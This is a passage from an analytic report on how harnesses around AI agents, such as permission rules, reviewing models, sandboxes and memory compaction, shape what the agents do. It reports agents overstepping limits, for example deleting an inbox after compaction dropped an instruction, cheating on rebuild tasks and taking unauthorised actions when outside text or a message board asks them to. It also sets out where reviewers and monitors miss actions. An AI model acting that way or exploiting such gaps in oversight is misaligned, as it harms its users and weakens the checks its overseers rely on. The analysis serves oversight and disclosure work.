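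Finally, the harness may switch models. Claude Code has a setting for a fallback model in case the main one fails, and Google's Gemini CLI uses a classifier to choose a model for each request. Some switches are for safety, as when Anthropic passes cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers have blocked to the older Opus 4.8. If the October invoice were for testing a bookshop's network security, such a classifier might flag it by mistake, and the older model would write the covering email. Unlike a veto, a switch lets the work continue, but a different model now makes the proposals, though the permission rules downstream can stay the same. The owner who finds an error in the email may then blame the wrong model.

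### Permission layers in Claude Code and Codex CLI

The most systematic outside account of such checks is *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them coding agents. The team chose systems that differed in design philosophy, maturity and market position, from the four big model developers' own products to a research agent of roughly 100 lines. They examined one fixed version of each along the same seven dimensions: the main loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination between agents, and extensions. Eight of the systems had appeared in an April 2026 edition, so the team could also compare their April and July code. They didn't run benchmarks or rank the products.

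This method can show that a check exists and where it sits, but not how often it fires or how well it works. The evidence is also uneven. The study used a July release of Codex CLI, the open-source version of Codex that runs in a terminal. For Claude Code, it relied on a copy of the source that had circulated since March, so it compares an older Anthropic product with a newer OpenAI one.

Barbaste and colleagues describe three permission layers in Claude Code and four in Codex. The first layer in Codex is a set of rules that allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. A rule can include test cases, so that a badly written one fails as soon as Codex loads it. The second layer is hooks, small programs that a user or company can attach to events such as "before the agent uses a tool". The hooks have nearly the same names as those in Claude Code. The third layer is the reviewing model, and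 the fourth is a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Both products apply fixed rules first, then use a reviewing model for harder cases, with a person or the operating system as a backstop.

The table combines the study's findings with the two companies' own documentation of their reviewers.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Deny rules beat allow rules in every mode | Rules allow, forbid or require a prompt |
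| What skips the reviewer | Read-only tools, narrow allow rules, edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox and rules already permit |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages and tool requests | A short transcript with tool results, and the request |
| Repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the turn ends |
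| Operating-system sandbox | Optional | Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows |

The row on what skips the reviewer is the most important. In Codex the sandbox comes first, and the reviewer receives only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never went to review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Claude Code's reviewer, by contrast, checks a shell command whether or not a sandbox will contain it, unless an allow rule has already let it through. "The action passed review" therefore means something different in each product.

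Both companies also let customers change the arrangement. Codex users can replace the reviewer's policy with their own wording, though a company's managed settings take precedence. In Codex, the user remains the default reviewer and auto-review is optional, according to OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic, by contrast, made auto mode, in which the model reviews actions, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan. A customer who had never changed the settings could therefore find a classifier making decisions the customer had made the week before. This change did not require new weights, so it supports premise 1, the claim that behaviour depends on parts outside the model.

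Careful outsiders have so far had mixed results when they read a system's code instead of relying on its developer's disclosures. Liu and colleagues count seven safety layers in Claude Code, while Barbaste and colleagues count three, because Liu's team includes steps such as hiding banned tools and dropping a session's permissions when the user resumes it later. The two teams also disagree about the number of built-in tools (at most 54 against 43). Barbaste and colleagues admit that their April edition named the wrong language for Codex's rules. In April they also wrote that Codex, unlike Claude Code, had no reviewing model, but this central comparison no longer held by July.

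The other harnesses handle the same proposed action differently. Mistral Vibe has detailed permission patterns but no reviewing model. OpenCode allows nearly everything inside a project by default. Hermes blocks a short list of catastrophic commands even when the user has turned approvals off. Pi deliberately leaves such protections to extensions because its developers think users would mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary. A destructive command from the same model could run immediately in Pi but go through several checks in Codex.

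The study strongly supports premise 1 if "behaviour" means which actions take effect, but much less if it means how well an agent does its job. Developers reported that Mini-SWE-Agent, the 100-line research program, solved at least 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. The reported figures were 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the developers tested their own systems with different models at different times, but they suggest that a capable model needs little code around it to fix bugs. Barbaste and colleagues observe that most of the extra code in the large products serves other purposes, such as safety and user experience.

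### Why a reviewer's catch rate isn't enough

Developers have begun to publish how often their reviewing models catch bad actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions of that sort, or about nine, so one more miss would move the figure by about two percentage points. These published figures are useful, but they describe only the reviewer, and a customer needs to know about the whole path from proposal to action.

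In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 1,000 bad proposals, and the reviewer catches 90% of those it examines. If every proposal reaches the reviewer, it catches 900 and 100 pass.

Now suppose fixed rules send only 60% of the bad proposals to the reviewer and let the rest through. The reviewer examines 600 and catches 540, so 60 pass. Together with the 400 that were never reviewed, 460 bad proposals get through.

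If coverage is full again but the reviewer is unavailable 5% of the time, it examines 950 bad proposals and misses 95 of them. If the harness allows actions by default when no verdict arrives, the 50 unexamined proposals also pass, for a total of 145. If it blocks them by default, only the 95 pass.

| Invented case | Examined | Missed by the reviewer | Passed without review | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
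| Full coverage | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60% coverage | 600 | 60 | 400 | 460 |
| Unavailable 5% of the time, default allow | 950 | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| Unavailable 5% of the time, default block | 950 | 95 | 0 | 95 |

One published catch rate, 90%, fits all four outcomes, and the worst lets through almost five times as many bad actions as the best. The general formula is short. Let *r* be the catch rate, *c* the share of bad proposals that the rules send to the reviewer, and *u* the share of the time that the reviewer is unavailable. Let *d* be 1 if the default is to allow and 0 if it is to block. The share of bad proposals that pass is then

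(1 − *c*) + *c* × [(1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*) + *u* × *d*].

If the reviewer sees only 60% of 1,000 bad proposals, 400 would get through even if it caught every one it saw. A reviewer that catches 90% of the bad proposals it sees would let 460 through in total. Improving its catch rate to 99% would reduce that total by 54, while raising coverage to 70% would reduce it by 90.

The sum counts every bad proposal equally, which is too pessimistic for a well-designed system. Rules usually let an action skip review because someone thinks it can do little harm or is easy to undo. A mistaken edit to a draft invoice isn't as bad as a mistaken payment. The sum also ignores good proposals, and blocking by default would stop 5% of those too. Still, gaps in coverage do occur in practice. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found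 that 36.8% of the actions that changed something fell outside the scope of Claude Code's reviewer.

Barbaste and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer blocks an action by default if it times out or returns a garbled verdict. According to OpenAI's documentation, the main agent is told that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Claude Code defaults to human approval in at least one situation. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a session starts in manual mode if auto mode isn't available to it. However, if the person in the invented example blocked bad actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, about 43 of the 50 unreviewed proposals would pass, for a total of 138, nearly as many as if the harness had allowed all 50.

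Both companies' reviewers also have difficulty when it's unclear what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't obviously permit an agent to overwrite the project's history. OpenAI tested auto-review on dots with 30 disallowed actions in each of several categories, and it did slightly worse where the user's authorisation was ambiguous. A better model may help, and clearer instructions from the owner would too. A fixed rule avoids the problem because applying it doesn't require interpreting what anyone said.

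### One model in two harnesses

The cleanest test of premise 1 keeps the model fixed and changes what surrounds it. OpenAI did something close to this when it launched dots. It ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated office work in both the dots and Codex harnesses and counted cases of severe misalignment, meaning seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't authorised. The tests were a harder version of an existing set, and OpenAI had picked the cases most likely to go wrong, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

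The overall rate of severe misalignment was similarly low in both set-ups, although they differed in ways that ought to affect it. The rate was 0.84% with dots and slightly higher with Codex, and the rates for particular categories varied modestly. OpenAI had written a separate confirmation policy for dots because they work for long periods without prompting, while the Codex runs used the Codex default. The dots harness also gave the policy higher priority among the model's instructions.

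This result counts against a strong version of premise 1. Someone who had read a full description of both harnesses and predicted a large difference in severe misalignment would have been wrong. Most of Astra's restraint seems to carry over from one harness to the other. Two things limit this conclusion. First, fewer than one run in a hundred goes badly wrong, which leaves little room for a better policy to lower the rate. Second, OpenAI changed the harness, the policy and the policy's priority together, so opposite effects may have cancelled out. More independence may have made the agent misbehave more, while a stricter policy may have made it misbehave less. Running dots with the Codex policy would help to separate these effects.

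The tests by human attackers suggest the opposite. OpenAI had people inside and outside the company try to make dots disclose private information or exceed their instructions, often by posing as colleagues or online services. Most attempts failed, but early rounds found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policies, which mitigated the problems in the selected scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told a dot never to ask permission. OpenAI describes the fix as a change to the policies and not to Astra's weights, which is the result to expect if premise 1 is true. This evidence is weaker than the 0.84% figure because OpenAI gives no rates from before and after the change, and it acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain.

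These findings are compatible, because changing a confirmation policy can repair a particular failure without moving an average that was already low. The repair was in the policy's wording, which suggests that disclosing the text is more useful than stating only that a policy exists. The phrase "outside the model" also needs qualifying, because a confirmation policy sits in the harness but is a set of instructions that takes effect only if the model follows it, whereas a spending cap in code doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

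OpenAI also checked whether its misuse monitors for dangerous biological and cyber activity worked equally well in both harnesses. The monitors blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in each. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in the baseline. These results show that a new harness need not weaken an existing check. They are reassuring but not very surprising, because OpenAI had carried the same safeguards over from one harness to the other.

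Permission settings made a larger difference in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which text from an outside source was meant to turn an agent against its user. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time (about 137 of 720 runs) in Full Access mode, which drops the usual restrictions, and 5.83% of the time (about 42 runs) with auto-review on. The difference was probably larger here because Sol was more vulnerable to begin with, which left more attacks for the settings to stop.

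The same evaluation shows how much the model matters. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran in Claude Code with permission checks bypassed, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Replacing Sol with one of these models therefore reduced successful attacks by more than adding a reviewer to Sol did. However, Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published the result, OpenAI had already updated auto-review by the time it was published, and the tests left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. These limitations affect the comparison between Sol's two settings less than the comparison between the companies.

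## Where a deployed system keeps its memory

A confirmation policy written as instructions works only while the model can read it. A model keeps nothing between calls except its weights, so the harness has to supply anything else it should know on every call, and that information has to be stored somewhere. A *memory substrate* is any place where information persists and can affect later behaviour, such as the weights or a text file of notes. Most agents have several, so asking whether an agent "has memory" tells a buyer very little. The buyer needs to know who writes to each substrate, when the system reads it, how long the contents last, and who can inspect or delete them.

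### Eight kinds of memory

| Substrate | Who writes it | When the system reads it | How long it lasts | Who can inspect or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, in training | At every call | Until the developer replaces the model | For closed models, only the developer, which can't read them like text either |
| Context window | The harness, from instructions, messages, tool results and the model's outputs | At every call | Until compaction or the end of the session | The user sees part of it |
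| Retained private reasoning | The model | At later calls in the same conversation | Until the harness drops or summarises it | Usually only the provider |
| Compaction summary | A model, usually the one doing the work | At every call after compaction | Until the next compaction rewrites it | Varies; some users can steer what it keeps |
| Files and notes | The user, colleagues or the agent | At the start, or when the agent opens them | Until someone edits or deletes them | Anyone with access to the folder |
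| Searchable store | Usually the harness, automatically | When the agent searches it | Until someone deletes the entries | Whoever controls the database |
| User profile | The user or the agent | Usually at the start of each session | Across tasks, until someone edits it | The user, if the product allows it |
| Memory shared between agents | Any agent with access | When an agent receives it or looks it up | From one task to indefinitely | Whoever runs the shared space |

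The weights of the design studio's assistant hold general knowledge, such as what an invoice is, but nothing about Harbour Books unless the developer trains on the studio's conversations. Everything else in the table reaches the model through the context window, so a stored note has no effect unless the harness loads it there.

Users see only part of that window. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code always loads a system prompt first, which the user never sees. In Anthropic's example session, this prompt takes up 4,200 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). The user's instruction files, the agent's saved notes and the names of some tools also load before the user types anything. Users can run one command to see how much space each category takes up and another to open the instruction and memory files for editing.

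Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven harnesses and found that the big developers' products now differ most in the memory that outlasts a session, especially in who writes it and who reviews it. Codex gives the agent the most freedom. A background process extracts memories from recent sessions, removes secrets and saves the rest in a database. A second agent, in a sandbox without network access, then merges the saved memories into files that later sessions load. Gemini CLI also has a background agent that reads finished sessions, but its proposals wait in an inbox until the user approves them.

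Hermes keeps one file for general notes, limited to 2,200 characters, and one about the user, limited to 1,375. OpenHands tells the model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md, which also holds a project's instructions, so someone reading it later may not be able to tell the owner's rules from the agent's notes. Pi and Mini-SWE-Agent are designed to keep only the record of each session. "It remembers your preferences" could describe a note that the user approved or one that an agent wrote in the background, and a user who wants to correct a mistake needs to know which.

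None of the eleven relies mainly on embeddings, which represent text as numbers so that software can search by meaning. Hermes finds old conversations by matching text in a database, without calling a model. This makes recall predictable, but a search for "Harbour Books" could miss a conversation in which the owner only called it "the bookshop".

Agents can also pass memory to each other. When Claude Code delegates research to a subagent, the subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary with a little metadata. This keeps long files out of the main agent's window, but the main agent can't see what the subagent left out. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns of the opposite problem, where a carelessly created subagent can inherit the conversation it was supposed to audit independently.

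A shared space may also contain text from strangers. OpenAI tested this with a message board where apparent fellow agents asked for private information or illicit access. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol took the specified unauthorised action 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The dots confirmation policy restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it, and dots didn't engage with the board. The policy may have reduced the newer model's exposure to these requests, which it already resisted.

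### What compaction keeps and drops

*Compaction* replaces a long conversation history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Seven of the eleven harnesses do it in roughly the same way, by having a model summarise the history when it approaches a set length. In the Claude Code source that Barbaste and colleagues read, this happens when the conversation comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit. The harness replaces images with placeholders, groups the messages, asks a model for a summary and marks the boundary between old and new. It then restores some recently used files.

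The harnesses differ in what they leave unsummarised. Gemini CLI keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word. Hermes keeps the first three messages and a stretch at the end, stores the full old session, and links the new one to it. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back beside the summary. OpenCode keeps the last two user turns. An instruction in the user's opening message would survive word for word in Hermes, but whether it survived in OpenCode would depend on the summariser.

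In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost much of her email when her OpenClaw agent deleted her inbox despite an instruction to ask first (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). The same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced Yue's explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction. Her trial on the small inbox couldn't have revealed the fault because the history never grew long enough to be compacted.

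In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted it to go on but did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

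The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing (37%) and 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted because a summary could also misdescribe the task. In one session, the summary described a request for suggestions as a task of deleting promotional mail and spam.

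Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. Summaries in current products probably keep more, because the researchers mostly tested small open-weight models and inserted the constraints into long histories, many of them stitched together from separate conversations.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and also examined 44 real coding sessions. According to a model used as a judge, summaries in those sessions kept 81% of 269 user constraints. They dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the statements about what to leave alone. "Never email clients without asking" is the kind of instruction they dropped most often.

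This loss may not show up in a benchmark score. In one test, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Yet for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting early and often made no measurable difference to task scores, because the agents could reread their own work on disk. The rules were not on disk, so the agents could not recover them this way. This is good evidence for premise 3, that a description can reveal something tests miss. However, cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't have started it.

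Saving the complete history to a file before each compaction didn't help either. The agent had the file's location, but no model scored reliably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes two ways a rule can lose its force. A summary can delete it during compaction, or the model's attention can be diluted in a very long context, where the rule is still present but has less influence. The paper proposes pinning constraints so that compaction can't remove them. Wang and colleagues built a similar system, in which a small model reads only the user's messages and copies standing constraints into a separate list, which the harness attaches to each summary. This preserved at least 90% of constraints in all three of their test settings. On two-option questions about what to do next, the share of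 compliant answers rose from about 54% to at least 93%. A pinned list fixes deletion, but it may do less about diluted attention, because in that case the rule is already in the context.

### One instruction in three places

The studio's owner decides that the assistant should never email clients without asking. What happens to that instruction depends on where the owner puts it.

| Where the instruction is | After compaction | In the next task |
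|---|---|---|
| Typed into the conversation | Survives if the harness exempts it or the summary includes it | Gone if the task starts a new conversation |
| In a file that the harness reloads | Returns in full | Applies in the same project but not in others |
| In a profile shared across tasks | Returns in full if the harness reloads the profile | Applies everywhere, wanted or not |

In the first version, the owner types the instruction and then spends hours with the assistant matching payments to invoices. When the history fills up, the harness compacts it into a summary, which includes the £1,850 Harbour Books owes and the next step, chasing overdue bills. At four o'clock, the model proposes sending a reminder. The proposal is reasonable given the model's context, which contains nothing to suggest that it should ask first.

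If each compaction had a 63% chance of keeping the instruction, the rate from the real coding sessions, and nothing restored it, the instruction would have roughly a 25% chance (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63) of surviving three compactions. The true figure could well be higher, since an instruction that makes it into one summary may be more likely to make it into the next.

In the second version, the owner writes the instruction in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file, in the project's main folder. According to Anthropic, most of the content loaded at startup returns automatically after compaction, and a rule in this file persists. But Claude Code loads an instruction file in a subfolder only when the agent works with a file there, and treats it as part of the conversation, which compaction summarises. If the owner had put the rule in a folder called "clients", it could be lost at three o'clock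 and not return until the agent next opened a file in that folder.

An ordinary document is even less dependable. After compaction, Claude Code rereads up to five of the files the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. A file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a reference to its location. If the instruction is on page 12 of a long office manual, the agent's context will include the manual's location but not the rule.

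The third version puts the instruction in a profile that every task loads. On Tuesday, the assistant works on a different project and still asks before emailing a client. But on Wednesday, when it's supposed to send a routine newsletter overnight, it stops at 2 a.m. to wait for permission. The newsletter task might also have its own instruction to send without asking, which would contradict the profile. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules in its instruction files.

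Hermes loads its profile as a fixed snapshot, so a change made during a session updates the file on disk but not the copy the model is already using. An owner who opens the file and sees the new instruction might wrongly assume the current session is following it.

All three versions still depend on the model's compliance. A permission rule that requires approval for every email doesn't, and compaction can't remove it.

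### Two experiments on ARC-AGI-3

Memory settings can also change how capable a model appears. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by acting. A model is scored on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, originally tested every model through the same deliberately plain harness.

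GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) attributes much of this low score to two features of the harness. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply or act, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

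OpenAI reran the public games with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, retaining private reasoning from one action to the next and replacing truncation with compaction. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The company says that retaining reasoning improved Sol's play and that compaction then improved it further, but it publishes a score only for the two together. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since it recommends that developers use its own interface with these settings.

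ARC Prize found a similar pattern when it tested a newer model in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a semi-private set of games from two harnesses. The standard one lets the model choose visible notes to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves OpenAI's stored reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

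| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, standard harness ($ thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
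| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, at different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between harnesses ranged from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 points at low effort. The adapter was cheaper throughout. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, it was about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

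ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures a model's performance with the memory features its developer built, which is closer to what that developer's customers would use. A buyer choosing between two companies' models might start with the standard harness score, but the adapter score matters more to someone who already uses Codex.

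Neither experiment can separate the effects of the two settings. That would take four runs: with neither change, with retained reasoning only, with compaction only, and with both. OpenAI published the first and last for Sol. If Sol had scored 35% with retained reasoning alone, compaction would have added little. If it had scored 15%, compaction would have seemed essential, or the two settings would have seemed to work well only together.

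In the table's bottom row, Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. If the model writes no private reasoning at that setting, retained reasoning can't explain the score, and compaction or some other feature of the adapter must account for most of the gain.

ARC Prize can't settle the matter by reading the stored reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't show it. The visible notes are much easier to study because an outsider can check them against the game. In one game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and what the player was carrying. For the hidden reasoning, an outsider can observe only that the score changes when the adapter is used. The standard harness may also put Astra at a disadvantage that has little to do with the games, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available.

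TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between their scores in the same harness, where Astra got 62.7% and Sol got 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in the model, so the article's title overstates the harness's role. Sol also reached only 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's preferred memory settings, so those settings alone don't produce a near-perfect score.

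These results support premise 1 more strongly than the comparison of dots with Codex did, where changing the harness barely altered the rate of severe misalignment. Memory matters a great deal in a long game whose rules the player has to discover, but it may matter much less to whether a model does something seriously harmful.

### When tasks follow one another

An agent can also carry too much from one task into the next. This could help explain why dots overstepped unstated limits more often in longer chains of tasks. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and last from five to ten, the share of flagged samples rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

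All the tasks in a chain ran in one persistent environment. The flagged actions, such as editing a shared document or carrying information between unrelated tasks, went beyond the task but had limited consequences. In the studio, the assistant might mention Harbour Books' discount in a quote for another client. Compaction might even prevent that mistake by removing the discount from the context.

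The test doesn't isolate memory as the cause of the increase, because a longer chain gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong even if its memory is perfect. If every task has the same independent probability of a flag, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks implies about 1.3% per task, and twelve tasks would produce flags in about 14% of samples. On this assumption, length alone would account for more than half of the rise. The remaining five or six points could reflect old information interfering with new tasks, harder tasks later in the chain, or random variation.

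When OpenAI set reasoning budgets explicitly, results stayed about the same for shorter chains and improved for longer ones. More reasoning may help an agent work out which permission applies to which task, even when its stored information is the same. A better test of memory would run identical tasks twice with the same business records available, clearing the conversation between tasks in only one of the runs.

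Elapsed time alone didn't seem to do much harm. In a separate test with a simulated clock, Astra failed to respect a warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and 15.4% with a four-hour budget. A dot that waits several hours for a reply is probably less of a concern than one that handles ten requests in that time.

### Layered mutability

Some parts of an agent change every few minutes, while others stay the same for months, and the parts its owner can read most easily may not matter most. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) organises these parts into five layers. The first two are the model's original training and the later training that shapes its defaults and refusals. The third is the agent's self-description, usually a text file about its role and character. The fourth is persistent memory. The fifth, which applies only to systems that retrain themselves, is any change to the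 weights caused by the agent's own activity.

A person can compare two versions of a self-description line by line and restore the old one. Stored memories are also readable, but it's hard to tell how strongly each will affect a future decision. A change to the weights shows up only in behaviour. Tallam argues that a layer is hardest to govern when it changes often, strongly affects the rest of the system, resists reversal and is difficult to observe. The paper combines these four properties in a score:

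*g* = *μ* × *c* × (1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

Here *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* is how much it affects other parts, *r* is how easily someone can reverse a change and *o* is how observable it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.05 prevents division by zero. Tallam gives the self-description the highest rate of change, 1.00, but it is fully visible and easy to restore, so its score is only 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05, or 0.02. Memory changes less often, at 0.70, but scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or 0.61. Tallam chose these inputs for illustration, so the ranking isn't a measurement. The formula does explain why a file that changes daily can be less worrying than a memory store that changes weekly.

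Tallam also ran a small experiment on whether restoring the visible layer restores behaviour. An agent started with a careful self-description, which Tallam replaced with a decisive one that discouraged caveats. The agent then had a series of conversations with users who asked for speed, and it could save what it learned. Finally, Tallam restored the careful description but left the memories in place. Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers to five workplace problems were, from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 0.68 of the change remained, calculated as (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0).

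The result shows that restoring one file may not restore an agent's behaviour, but it's weak evidence of drift. Tallam used one model family and only five problems. More seriously, the saved conversations contained direct requests, such as one to remember that the team valued speed over completeness. An agent that still follows such a request after someone edits its self-description may be doing what its users want. The experiment also had no run in which the agent received the same requests but kept the careful description throughout. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the temporary change of description would have had no lasting effect.

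The framework also has no separate place for the context window, compaction summaries or retained private reasoning. These can change many times in an hour, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that they can matter more than the amount of reasoning a customer pays for. They can also hold extra copies of the same information. For example, the assistant may have copied "never email clients without asking" from the profile into a project note. If the studio's owner later deletes the instruction from the profile, the assistant could keep asking until someone finds the note.

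## What an architectural disclosure would contain

The studio's owner can look for that leftover note only if they know that the assistant keeps notes of its own and may copy instructions into them. The developer could tell them this in one sentence. But a developer who agreed to "disclose the architecture" could publish anything from that sentence to the complete source code.

### Five levels of detail

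Suppose the studio's assistant can also pay suppliers, up to a limit of £2,000 per payment.

At level 1, the developer only names the assistant's parts: a payment limit, an approval step, a reviewing model and a store of notes. A buyer then knows which parts to ask about, but can't tell whether the limit covers every payment or whether the reviewing model is on by default. The buyer also can't conclude that the assistant lacks an unlisted part unless the developer says the list is complete.

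*Level 2: a diagram of connections.* Arrows show where a proposed payment goes and where each store gets its contents. An arrow from incoming email to the notes would show a buyer that a stranger's text can end up in the assistant's memory. An arrow that bypasses the reviewing model would show that some actions skip review, but not how many. If the owner approves a £2,400 payment that the limit forbids, the diagram doesn't show whether the payment goes through.

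*Level 3: rules of precedence, defaults and retention.* The developer states that the limit overrides the owner, that the harness blocks a payment if the reviewing model fails to answer, and that notes last until the owner deletes them. A reader can then predict how a particular conflict will be resolved without testing it, but can't tell how good the reviewing model's judgement is. The developer should also mark which rules the software enforces and which are only instructions to the model, since a reader would otherwise trust both equally.

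*Level 4: code or configuration.* This includes the program, the settings and the wording of any confirmation policy. Readers can use it to answer questions that nobody thought to cover in prose, such as whether two payments of £1,500 to the same supplier on the same day count as one. But they can't be sure that the published code matches the copy that is running, or that a customer's settings match the defaults. Reading code also takes skill, and even the expert teams who studied Claude Code's source disagreed about its safety layers.

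*Level 5: evidence that each part works.* The developer publishes dated test results for each part and states which version it tested. A reader can infer that the limit held in those tests, but not that it will hold in conditions nobody tried. A developer can publish these results without releasing any code, so level 5 doesn't depend on level 4.

Level 3 is probably the most useful for the studio's owner. It takes about a page, requires no programming knowledge, and covers who can overrule whom and what the system keeps, both of which current system cards mostly leave out.

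### Three existing formats

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card. The team works at the software company Red Hat, and the proposal borrows a good deal from how software companies handle security flaws. Each known hazard gets a public number, and the card records which version fixed it.

The card has an essential section called the system blueprint, which gives a level 2 overview, with diagrams, of the AI and non-AI components, the data flows between them and where the models run. The "agentic architecture", however, is optional, as are the hosting platform and open-source components such as databases. A vendor could therefore publish every essential item for the studio's assistant without explaining how the assistant decides to pay someone.

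The card's essential components also leave out how long a system keeps data, even though Sidhpurwala and colleagues make a good case for disclosing memory. They point out that when an assistant looks things up in a company's documents, the risk often depends more on who can read the database and what the system caches than on the base model. With those details, an investigator could trace a leak to a cache that kept data too long.

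The worked example is a health chatbot. Users have tricked it into giving dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends, so the engineers make a separate safety model more sensitive to such questions and add a line to the chatbot's instructions. The change log for version 1.3 lists the hazard number, the fix and the parts affected. This is better than most real change logs, but it doesn't establish whether the safety model can block an answer the chatbot would otherwise give. The log also has no entry for version 1.1, and the entry for 1.2 reports an adjustment to "model parameters" for speed that affected no safety components, which readers have to take on trust.

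The team wants software to generate the card whenever a company builds a new version of its product, so that the card is less likely to be out of date.

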